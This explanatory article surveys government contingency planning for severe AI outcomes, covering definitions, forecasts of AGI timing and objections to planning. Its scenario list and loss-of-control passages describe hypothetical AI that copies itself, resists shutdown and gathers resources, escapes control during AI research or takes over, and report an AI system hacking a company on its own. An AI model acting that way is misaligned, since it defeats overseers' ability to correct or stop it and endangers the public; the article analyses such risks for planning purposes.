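# Government planning for unlikely but very harmful AI outcomes

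## What contingency planning for AI means

Contingency planning means deciding in advance how to respond to an event that may never happen. Governments do it for floods, epidemics, terrorist attacks and power grid failures. Since about 2024, a growing number of researchers and some officials have argued that governments should also do it for artificial intelligence (AI). Leading AI companies say their systems may match or surpass people at most mental work within a few years, though many outsiders doubt it. Advocates of planning argue that a government can share this doubt and still want a plan, because the harm could be very large and the time to react very short.

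The standard definition of contingency planning comes from the glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). UNDRR's *Contingency planning* (2017) describes a process in which the people responsible analyse risks and settle roles, resources and lines of communication in advance. They work from scenarios, which are possible futures used to test decisions, whether or not anyone expects them to happen. They also have to update and exercise the plan regularly. A contingency plan records who decides, on what evidence, with what powers and with what resources. The companion entry, UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017), concerns disasters that are "likely, imminent or current", whereas contingency planning also covers those that are merely possible. Much of the disagreement over AI concerns this difference between likely and merely possible disasters.

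### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Definitions vary, so a forecast date means little without the forecaster's definition. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has collected several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed five levels instead of a single threshold. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) require AI only to match people, and only at economically useful cognitive work. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI would have human-level or better intelligence across "a wide variety" of cognitive tasks. A system could meet Mitre's definition years before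 OpenAI's, because it could handle a wide variety of cognitive tasks without outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, much of which is physical.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. A chess program doesn't qualify, because it beats everyone at only one thing. *Hyper intelligence*, a reference page from IEEE, a professional body for engineers, credits Nick Bostrom's 2014 analysis with formalising many of the main arguments about superintelligence.

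A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or a similar level of AI will arrive. Useful timelines give probabilities by date, such as a hypothetical 10% by 2028 and 50% by 2036, because a single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is.

A tail risk, named for the thin ends of a probability curve, is an outcome that people judge unlikely but that would cause very great harm. Not everyone thinks that very harmful AI outcomes are unlikely. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, found that many top AI researchers and executives regard a major incident as inevitable.

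Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. Sources also define this term differently, so two ministries that agree to plan for it could be preparing for different events. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with expert advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) requires only that human oversight fail to adequately constrain an autonomous system, with potentially catastrophic consequences. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works on the subject and found that some definitions include failures that already happen, while others apply only to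 superintelligent systems.

Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes or on how causes lead to effects. An insurer pricing flood cover faces ordinary uncertainty, because it doesn't know whether the river will rise this year but can estimate the odds from a century of records. No such record exists for loss of control over AI. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement about it to different assumptions about what future systems will be able to do, what they will tend to do, and where people will deploy them. Experts therefore disagree about how loss of control would happen as well as how likely it is.

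### Forecasting, prevention, response and resilience

People conflate four activities when they talk about preparing for AI: forecasting an event, preventing it, preparing to respond to it, and making society better able to absorb it. Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to find flaws in the software that clears card payments, and brings down a country's network for a week. Bankers already take this kind of attack seriously. On April 7, 2026, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), bank chief executives held an urgent meeting with the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve about Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic with a new level of skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

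A forecaster would estimate in advance how likely such an attack is over the next two years and which advances in AI would make it more likely, but that estimate would not keep shops open during an attack. Prevention means that banks find and patch flaws before attackers can use them, or require a second proof of identity at login, and that the model's developer refuses to let it help with break-ins. Preparing to respond means that a named official has the authority to cut off the infected part of the network and knows what evidence to wait for, and that technicians have practised rebuilding the system from offline backups. Resilience means that shops can still take cash, a second network can carry wages and benefits, and households have enough cash at home for a few days.

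Funding one of these does not provide the others, but they do depend on each other. Cutting off part of a payment network is itself an outage, and an official will hesitate to order it if shops have no other way to trade. Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that leaders are more likely to authorise much larger shutdowns if they know that the country can bear the damage. Resilience also depends least on the forecast, because shops that can trade in cash can do so whether the outage was caused by AI or a storm.

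The literature does not use these terms consistently. Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Because this includes resisting shocks, patching and identity checks also count as resilience. They add that little concrete evidence exists on how well most such measures work against AI risks. The meaning of "preparedness" is even less settled. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, define it as efforts to predict, detect or prevent emergencies, which mostly covers the first two activities, though they also recommend response plans and drills. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, openly limit their subject to prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes, and leave emergency response to others. Gruetzemacher finds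 very little work on how to respond once an AI system already operates outside human control. A government could therefore fund a good deal of "AI preparedness" without giving anyone the authority to shut down an AI system.

### Why the question arises now

Many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 public call to prohibit its development. Opinion outside the companies varies much more. Negele and colleagues think AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, but stress how uncertain that is. Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration all plausible through 2030.

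Public institutions are slow by comparison. Zhang and colleagues report that China's cybersecurity standards committee released a draft guide to emergencies in generative AI services in December 2024 and issued the final text nine months later, in September 2025. Other parts of preparedness take longer than writing guidance. UNDRR's preparedness entry also lists stockpiles, training and field exercises, and says that legal and budgetary capacity must support them. Bengio and colleagues report that some of the security AI companies would need against the most capable thieves, such as protected hardware supply chains and facilities, would probably take years to put in place. If a capacity takes four years to build and the event might come in five, a government has to decide within a year whether to build it, even if forecasters still disagree.

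Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Contingency planning appeals to those who want a middle course, because much of it consists of drafts and rehearsals that do not yet commit anyone to anything. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, points out that governments already keep such drafts in arms control, finance and trade, including pre-negotiated treaties and amendments for use when an emergency creates demand for them. Few such drafts exist for AI. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergencies, finds no US federal plan for responding when a system crosses a dangerous threshold of capability.

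Curi reported in October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, and that many insiders expected a major one within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. This planning differs from public contingency planning because, by Curi's account, it centres on the political revolt that would follow such an event, and mainly on educating members of Congress beforehand.

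### Where the idea came from

Civil defence is the oldest of the models. Cold War governments built shelters, sirens and stockpiles in case of nuclear attack. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on that experience, and on American terrorism preparedness after September 11, 2001, for ideas about what households, firms and local governments could do about AI accidents. Pandemic planning is a more recent model. Wasil and colleagues point to the White House's Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, whose staff watch for biological threats, make sure that plans for specific ones exist, and keep the president informed. China has had a unified emergency system since the early 2000s. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

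Wasil and colleagues applied contingency planning to AI in 2024. They wrote three scenarios and asked what the US government could detect and do in each. In the first, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own AI research and loses control of the system. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. In the third, the safeguards on a publicly released model fail, and it helps someone develop a biological weapon. They proposed an AI emergency unit, a hotline with specialist staff, regular drills, and formal plans with triggers, which are observable events or thresholds, agreed in advance, that start a planned action.

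The method's obvious weakness, which they acknowledge, is that any story told in that much detail is improbable. They call their own account of an AI takeover quite unlikely. They aim for plausibility, and argue that scientific consensus might not arrive until an emergency is dangerously close.

In September 2024, an international group of AI experts, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, called on governments to set up institutions to prepare for AI emergencies. In February 2025, China's new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

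RAND, the American policy research organisation, began serious work on AI contingency planning in 2025. In March, Mitre told the Senate that AGI was plausible enough, and its consequences profound enough, for the national security community to plan for it. In July, Somani and colleagues reviewed the gaps in detecting, escalating and containing a loss of control. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) urged leaders to prepare whether they were bullish or bearish about the technology. RAND also ran crisis exercises, which Girven says are meant for preparedness rather than prediction. Outside RAND, participants in a Canadian workshop concluded that governments must prepare for the full range of AI futures (*AI National Security Scenarios*), and a contributor to The Strategist, an Australian policy site, wants Australia to include an AI crisis plan in its existing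 crisis framework.

### The outcomes planners have in mind

A good deal of AI safety research concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that preparing for AGI has to cover much more than that, because runaway progress in AI would bring a whole range of upheavals at once. Six outcomes come up most often:

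- A large cyberattack cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. The executives in Curi's report think this the likeliest first catastrophe.
- Someone without expert training uses an AI model to develop a biological weapon.
- People lose control of an AI system, which copies itself, resists shutdown and gathers resources.
- AI displaces workers much faster than they can find other jobs, and unrest follows.
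- A rival state makes a breakthrough, such as what Mitre calls a "wonder weapon": a cyber strike so complete that the victim cannot strike back.
- A small group uses AI to seize power for good. Larsen, Dean and colleagues, in *AI 2040*, recall predicting that the present race would end either in extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power.

These do not all suit the same kind of plan. The first three resemble the emergencies that civil defence and public health officials know, with an onset, a response and, hopefully, an end. Job loss fits less well. Bengio and colleagues expect evidence of it to emerge gradually, and economists still disagree about whether the overall effect will be modest or severe, so there may be no clear point at which anyone could declare an emergency. Planning for a seizure of power is difficult because the people in charge of the plan might be the ones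 who seize power. Planning for a rival's breakthrough can increase the fear that prompted it, and Mitre warns that states' beliefs about each other's progress could start a conflict even if those beliefs are false.

### The work in order

A government planning for AI contingencies has eight tasks. Their order is flexible, because planners will often have to return to an earlier task when a rehearsal goes badly.

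1. Decide whether to plan at all, given that the forecasts may well be wrong.
2. Estimate how likely the feared outcomes are, and by when.
3. Write scenarios and rehearse them with the people who would have to decide.
4. Choose which measures to take now and which to hold ready. The easiest to defend are no-regret measures, which are worth their cost whether or not the event happens.
5. Agree on the warning signs and triggers.
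6. Write the response plan, with names, powers and resources in it.
7. Work out whether the spending is justified, then win the budget and keep it through the years in which nothing happens.
8. Find out whether the country is in fact prepared, preferably before an emergency settles the matter.

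## Deciding whether to plan when the forecasts are probably wrong

The argument for planning despite doubts about the forecasts has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The event could happen within the period for which the government plans.
2. Its harm would be very large.
3. Useful preparation takes longer than the warning is likely to last.
4. A plan costs little beside the harm.
5. So the government should plan, even if it expects no event.

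This argument appeals to sceptics because it holds even if the event is unlikely. It does assume, though advocates seldom say so, that the plan would reduce the harm if the event happened. A plan that would fail is not worth funding, even if it costs little.

### Who makes the argument

Chorev and Predd point out that the September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. They argue that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take. They think AI could force leaders to change course in the same way this decade, and that some ideas that now seem unnecessary will seem obvious in hindsight.

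The history is suggestive, but Chorev and Predd chose three cases in which the surprise happened. To judge the value of planning, we would also need cases in which officials worried about a danger that never happened, and some evidence that a plan would have changed the outcome in the three chosen cases.

Mitre and Predd's case for planning in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* depends less on a date. They describe the threshold to AGI as unknown and perhaps unknowable, and expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and militaries regardless of when companies cross it. Participants at a meeting the Federation of American Scientists held with two members of Congress also broadly agreed that the risks grow as systems become more capable and autonomous, even though timelines are uncertain and people dispute what "AGI" means (FAS 2026).

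The Canadian workshop report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, responds most directly to people who doubt the forecasts. It says that remaining unprepared would be imprudent given the pace of progress, the money going into AI and the stated views of credible scientists, even though one may reasonably question whether AGI or superintelligence will be possible within five years. The report came out of a one-day meeting of about 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted the meeting, but the report's conclusions are not Canadian government policy.

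MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over research and greatly speeds up progress, is more likely than not this century and may well begin within a decade. For readers who are less sure, they argue that much of the preparation wastes little if it turns out not to be needed, and that waiting for certainty would mean preparing too late. They compare preparing early to buying home insurance, which is no longer possible once smoke is coming under the kitchen door.

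Comparing planning to insurance makes planning look a little better than it is. Insurers know roughly how many houses burn down each year, but nobody knows the odds of an intelligence explosion. A plan also might not help at all if one happens, whereas an insurance policy pays out if your house burns down.

### Why lead time matters most

Most people can easily accept the other premises. The first is only that the event is possible. A commentary in The Dispatch (2025) recommends starting from humility because no one knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do. Anyone that unsure can't rule the event out. The others are that the harm would be large, which holds because planners choose scenarios in which it is, and that drafting a plan costs little.

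The case for starting now depends on the premise about lead time. A government that accepted every other premise could still sensibly wait if it could count on more warning than it needed, because waiting would save money and let it plan with better information. The government therefore has to compare how much warning it will get with how much it needs, and nobody knows either well.

There is decent evidence that preparation is slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, that terms of office last years, and that people need time to learn a subject before making decisions about it. They also note that even during the COVID-19 emergency, with thousands of people dying, a key US meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has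 to give 15 days' notice of such meetings.

RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* lists a common finding from the organisation's AGI research, that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. Drawing on interviews and five crisis exercises, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) conclude in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, because the technology moves faster than policy. This is a reason to doubt that a plan relying on government alone would work, and to include companies and civil society in it.

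There is less evidence about warning time. *AI National Security Scenarios* raises the possibility that AGI and superintelligence could arrive in as little as one to two years, but does not offer this as an estimate. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that even visible warning signs may be ignored. If each advance is modest, officials may never agree that something serious is happening.

They also ask readers to imagine the technological progress of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. The thought experiment shows what would happen to decision-making if AI moved this fast, but it doesn't show that AI will.

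Governments have reason not to leave all the preparation to capable AI, even if it would speed up the work. Some dangers may arrive before AI can help with them, and some opportunities will close. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left to AI. For example, there is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better.

Their best example of an opportunity that closes is a bargain between the United States and China. As long as neither side knows who will reach superintelligence first, each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it has no reason to share. The premise that preparation needs lead time is therefore strong for treaties, laws, appointments and training, but weak for research that AI will soon do better than people.

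### Plans are easier to justify than programmes

The argument works best for plans that require little until something happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite "if-then commitments", under which a developer or government promises to apply a safeguard if tests reveal a dangerous capability. Until then, the main work is designing and running the tests. The think tank CNAS (2025) makes similarly modest requests for contingency planning for AI risk scenarios, so that the US government can act faster, and for a working group to coordinate that planning.

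Other proposals from the same advocates are far more burdensome. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries. *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments not only prepare but also prevent anyone, anywhere, from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. That may be the right policy, but it could delay medicines and economic growth for years, so the argument that planning takes few resources doesn't support it. To justify it, a government needs some idea of how likely the danger is.

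An expensive programme can also do harm if the forecast behind it is wrong. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that if governments or employers assume permanent automation is imminent, training and career pipelines could collapse, leaving too few people to do essential work. A ministry loses some staff time if it drafts a response to mass layoffs that never come, but it could be short of air traffic controllers for years if it stops training them because it expects AI to replace them soon.

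A government can have a plan in case the forecasts are right without acting as though they are. The objections below weaken the case for acting that way much more than the case for having a plan.

### "The forecasts are marketing"

AI companies profit when people believe that their products will soon transform the world. The magazine Current Affairs argues that the more people expect Anthropic to shape the future, the more valuable the company becomes and the richer its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gets. Some critics take no position on whether AGI is near but object to AI executives setting the agenda. Officials who start from a chief executive's scenario will focus on the dangers that interest the executive, while independent research may help them divide their effort more sensibly between near and distant risks.

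The usual reply is that a forecast can be self-serving and still be true. Current Affairs itself assumes "at least some chance" that Amodei is right, then asks why he is working so hard to build the technology. On this argument, planning is justified if there is some chance he is right, and a government can look for evidence of that in its own tests and in the opinions of researchers with no commercial interest in AI.

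The complaint about the agenda is harder to dismiss. Industry representatives took part in the Canadian workshop, and planning for AI without them would be hard. But companies have an interest in which scenarios a government rehearses and which powers it gives itself. Officials should hear what companies know and leave the choice of scenarios to people the companies don't pay.

### "Present harms need the attention"

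*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, distracts from harms people can observe today. It recommends dismissing low-confidence long-range forecasts. It also argues that a list of worried experts is weak evidence, since experts have the same cognitive biases as everyone else.

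Requiring confident forecasts before planning would exclude too much. No one can say with confidence when the next pandemic will begin, yet few people would close the pandemic planning office. And if forecasters can't be sure when AGI will arrive, they can't rule out its arrival by 2030.

The point about attention is stronger, because staff and ministers' time may be the main constraint on a cheap plan. If a small country has a dozen officials who understand advanced AI and six of them spend the year on takeover scenarios, only six remain for fraud, faulty benefit decisions and everything else.

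Advocates of planning can answer that the work overlaps, since the same officials and reporting lines can serve present and future emergencies. This is true of cyberattacks, which already happen and which more capable AI could make worse. It is much less true of discrimination. A hotline for runaway AI systems does not help someone who was denied a loan because of a biased model. Planning for speculative outcomes can therefore draw attention away from present harms, which is a good reason to keep such a plan small.

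### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the best-known sceptical alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so a "normal" technology can still be important. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and hospitals and other safety-critical users need evidence before they trust a new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform society over decades. They also expect people to keep control of it largely by familiar means, such as monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system may access.

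They favour resilience and research that reduces uncertainty over policies designed for superintelligence. They worry that drastic policies would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For instance, restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power in those companies and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow institutions hold back AI's effects and so give society time to adapt. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that institutions are slow, but expect technology to outpace them. They reason that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times faster than that done by humans. Once AI's contribution rivals the human one, they expect a century of technological progress in under ten years, though less of a speed-up in fields that depend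 on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

The main question is how much AI can do before the rest of society adopts it. Slow adoption protects an accountant whose firm takes ten years to reorganise. It gives less protection against an attacker, who can use a new model without anyone's permission, or against a failure inside the company that built the model, which will probably be its first user. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders can use AI too, and that companies can secure their own systems. That may be true, but it depends on defenders moving as quickly as attackers, and many defenders work in the slow institutions that the essay describes.

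The two sides disagree less about what to do first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States aim to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win a race to AGI or slow progress towards it. Much of the strategy is resilience. *AI National Security Scenarios* likewise predicts years of upheaval even if AI capabilities had stopped improving in 2026, because society would still be adopting the systems it already had, as it once did with electricity. The case for a large budget is therefore stronger for general resilience.

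Even a country with excellent backups needs to know who may order a company to disconnect a model, and on what evidence. Writing these rules down restricts no one until an emergency happens, so most of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to drastic intervention don't apply.

### Pascal's mugging

Some critics object that if the possible harm is vast enough, the argument can seem to justify any precaution, however small the probability of harm. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007 and Nick Bostrom turned into a dialogue in 2009. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for an enormous reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain that the mugger is lying, so the mugger offers a larger reward to make up for the low probability.

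Let *p* be the probability that the mugger will pay, *H* the size of the reward and *c* the value of the wallet. Handing over the wallet gains Pascal money in expectation whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *c*. However small *p* is, the mugger can promise an *H* greater than *c*/*p*. If the wallet holds $100 and the probability is one in a trillion, any promise above $100 trillion is enough. A lobbyist could play the same trick on a finance ministry by counting every person who might ever live among the victims of an AI disaster.

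Advocates of planning often reply that the probabilities are far higher than one in a trillion. Many forecasters agree, but their estimates vary widely, and a critic can reject them altogether.

A better reply is to check whether the plan is still worthwhile without the vast harm. This test leaves out future generations and counts only the kinds of damage governments already prepare for, such as a severe pandemic or a long power grid failure. There is still a respectable case for a small planning unit on those terms, because it costs so little. A worldwide halt to AI development would be much harder to justify, unless its supporters could show that the danger was fairly likely.

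Anyone who counts tiny probabilities in favour of a programme must also count those against it. A drastic programme carries its own small chance of disaster, for example if a rival mistakes it for preparation for war. The Pascal's mugging objection is strong against advocates who multiply a guessed probability by an astronomical estimate of the harm and ask for whatever the result would justify, but it has little force against a plan that would be worth having for ordinary reasons.

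### Planning could hasten a race or invite abuse

Preparation may also help cause the outcome it is meant to guard against. A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of an AI race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems in a hurry, not that the country would fall behind. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, worries about what the United States or China might do if it came to believe that the other was close to superintelligence. He proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

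*AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, an essay on preparing for a rapid change of strategy, however, says that contingency planning for transformative AI is already under discussion and need not provoke opposition. Whether it does will depend on what is in the plan. China is unlikely to feel threatened by an American plan to keep hospitals open during a cyberattack. But *AI National Security Scenarios* suggests that governments consider protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation". These are meant to prevent sudden escalation, but a rival could easily read them as a list of targets. Governments would do well to publish the defensive parts of their plans and discuss the rest with the rivals most likely to misread it.

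The other worry is that a leader could use powers meant for an AI emergency, such as the authority to seize data centres or cut off networks, to silence opponents at home. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people could use AI to seize power before AI could do so by itself, because a takeover is easier with the help of humans who already hold some power. They add that merging AGI development into a single project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but would concentrate power.

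Refusing to plan doesn't remove this danger. A frightened government without a plan will probably improvise, and improvised powers may have no limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the time to agree on limits is now, while virtually everyone in the United States might still accept that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once it becomes clear who stands to gain from such control, those people will resist limits. This is a good argument for a plan that includes expiry dates and court review from the start, but not for one that creates the powers and leaves the limits for later.

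### The case for prevention alone

The remaining objection is that the danger is too great for contingency planning. Yudkowsky, who described the mugging, is now one of the best-known advocates of halting AI development. According to a Lawfare review of his book with Nate Soares, they spend little time on when AGI will arrive, regard disaster as "horribly straightforward", and want to suspend all efforts to build thinking machines.

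*The Problem*, an essay in the same tradition, argues that there might be no time to respond, because AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against the best human professionals to never losing one. If AI overtook people in science and war as quickly, there would be almost no time to use a response plan. Go is an imperfect guide to how fast this would happen elsewhere, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. But the objection from advocates of a halt only requires the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence to be fairly short.

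They also fear that plans give false comfort. A minister who has an emergency plan ready may let a dangerous project continue when they would otherwise have stopped it.

*AI 2040* sets out a less absolute version of the prevention-first view. In its scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction. A country such as Canada or Kenya could not cause such a delay alone, and would still need a plan in case the United States and China failed to agree.

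A halt also needs its own contingency plans. Someone has to decide when to order it, how to find hidden projects and what to do if a country cheats. A halt would not remove existing models, and criminals could keep using them for cyberattacks.

In an online discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, a reader raised the objection that prevention should come first. The reply was that anyone who thinks an AI takeover is overwhelmingly the most likely result of superintelligence should indeed concentrate on preventing takeover, if necessary by preventing superintelligence, but that the choice of what to work on also depends on how likely takeover is and how much progress people can make on each problem.

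The objection may be right about the worst case. RAND researchers are still asking what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system. A government that thinks such a system is probably coming should put prevention first and state plainly in its response plan which events the plan could not handle.

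## Estimating how likely the scenario is

A government can justify an inexpensive plan by showing only that a crisis is possible, but to justify spending more, it needs an estimate of how likely the crisis is. The available forecasts differ by decades and often concern different events. A planner can combine them by choosing one event and one date, converting each forecast into a probability that the event happens by that date, and averaging the probabilities, weighted by how much the planner trusts each forecaster.

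Choosing which event to forecast is hard because some people think AGI is already here. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model and said that it likely marked the onset of AGI (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). When asked whether this was a formal declaration, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

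*Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't say which step took them into the cloud, but they know when they have climbed above it. Ord therefore forecasts AI's effects, asking when it could take over from humanity if it had the wrong aims, when it will have made half of all people permanently unemployable, and when it will have doubled the world's rate of technological progress. Governments would do well to copy this, because officials can find out whether half the population has become unemployable, but AGI is too vaguely defined for them to tell whether it has arrived.

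### What the companies forecast

Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind for 15 years and now chairs it, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In April 2026 he thought it very likely within five years. He later told an audience at Stanford to expect it in "2030 plus or minus a year", as quoted in Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*. By October he was telling the Wall Street Journal that it was two to three years away, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

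In another 2026 interview, which the newsletter The AI Corner summarised, Hassabis put the odds of AGI by 2030 at roughly 50%. That is compatible with a best guess of 2029 or 2030. A planner who hears "two to three years" and writes down 90% is far more confident than Hassabis.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic forecasts a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI with the combined abilities of a new nation of highly intelligent people. In a podcast in February 2026, he expected this within one to three years and gave it a 90% chance of happening within ten, according to the newsletter The VC Corner. A year earlier, Ord notes, Amodei had thought it possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. The date by which he is nearly sure it will happen is therefore about six years later, though he still thinks it could happen very soon.

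OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further than either in July 2026 and claimed that the singularity, the point at which technological progress moves beyond human control or prediction, had arrived. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) adds that he spoke days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own. His claim is of little use to planners because it gives no future date to test. OpenAI's internal targets are more useful. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the company aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by early 2028.

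### What independent forecasters expect

Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, asking when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Ord reports that the forecasts became about 30% shorter in the year between the surveys, but that the researchers still disagreed widely. The middle 80% of their combined probability ranged from years to centuries. Doing every task is a much higher bar than AGI, and the 2023 answers are now three years old.

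On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period.

The newest statements are from November 2026. Earlier that year, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, believed superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He thinks AI will then speed up its own development enough to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

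Two weeks later Patel hosted a debate between Ege Erdil, a researcher known for long timelines, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040*. Erdil gave around a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. *AI 2040* says more broadly that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years.

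### How earlier forecasts have fared

Many earlier forecasts were too slow. The Metaculus forecast fell by 45 years in five years, so either the original figure was well off or the new one is badly wrong. In a 2025 episode of the Limitless Podcast, Patel gave AGI a 60% chance by 2040, which now looks very cautious compared with his current view. Ord cites AI policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that "short" timelines once meant 10 to 20 years. Many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI within that time.

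Even people who trusted the trend may have underestimated the pace of progress. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk at MIT in about 2025, projected that AI would be able to complete a full day of intellectual work, with a 50% chance of success, in early 2027. It assumed that the length of task AI could complete would keep doubling roughly every seven months. By August 2026 OpenAI was demonstrating automated research that could do a week of a junior AI researcher's work, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME cover story. This is also some evidence that OpenAI met its research-intern target on time. Because OpenAI chose the demonstration, it is weaker evidence than a measured success rate, but it gives little reason to think the projection was too fast.

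Other forecasts of AI progress were too fast, or at least look doubtful. A few years ago Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027. By the beginning of 2026 his dates had moved later, and his median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. In January 2025 Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, which leaves a year for his forecast to come true.

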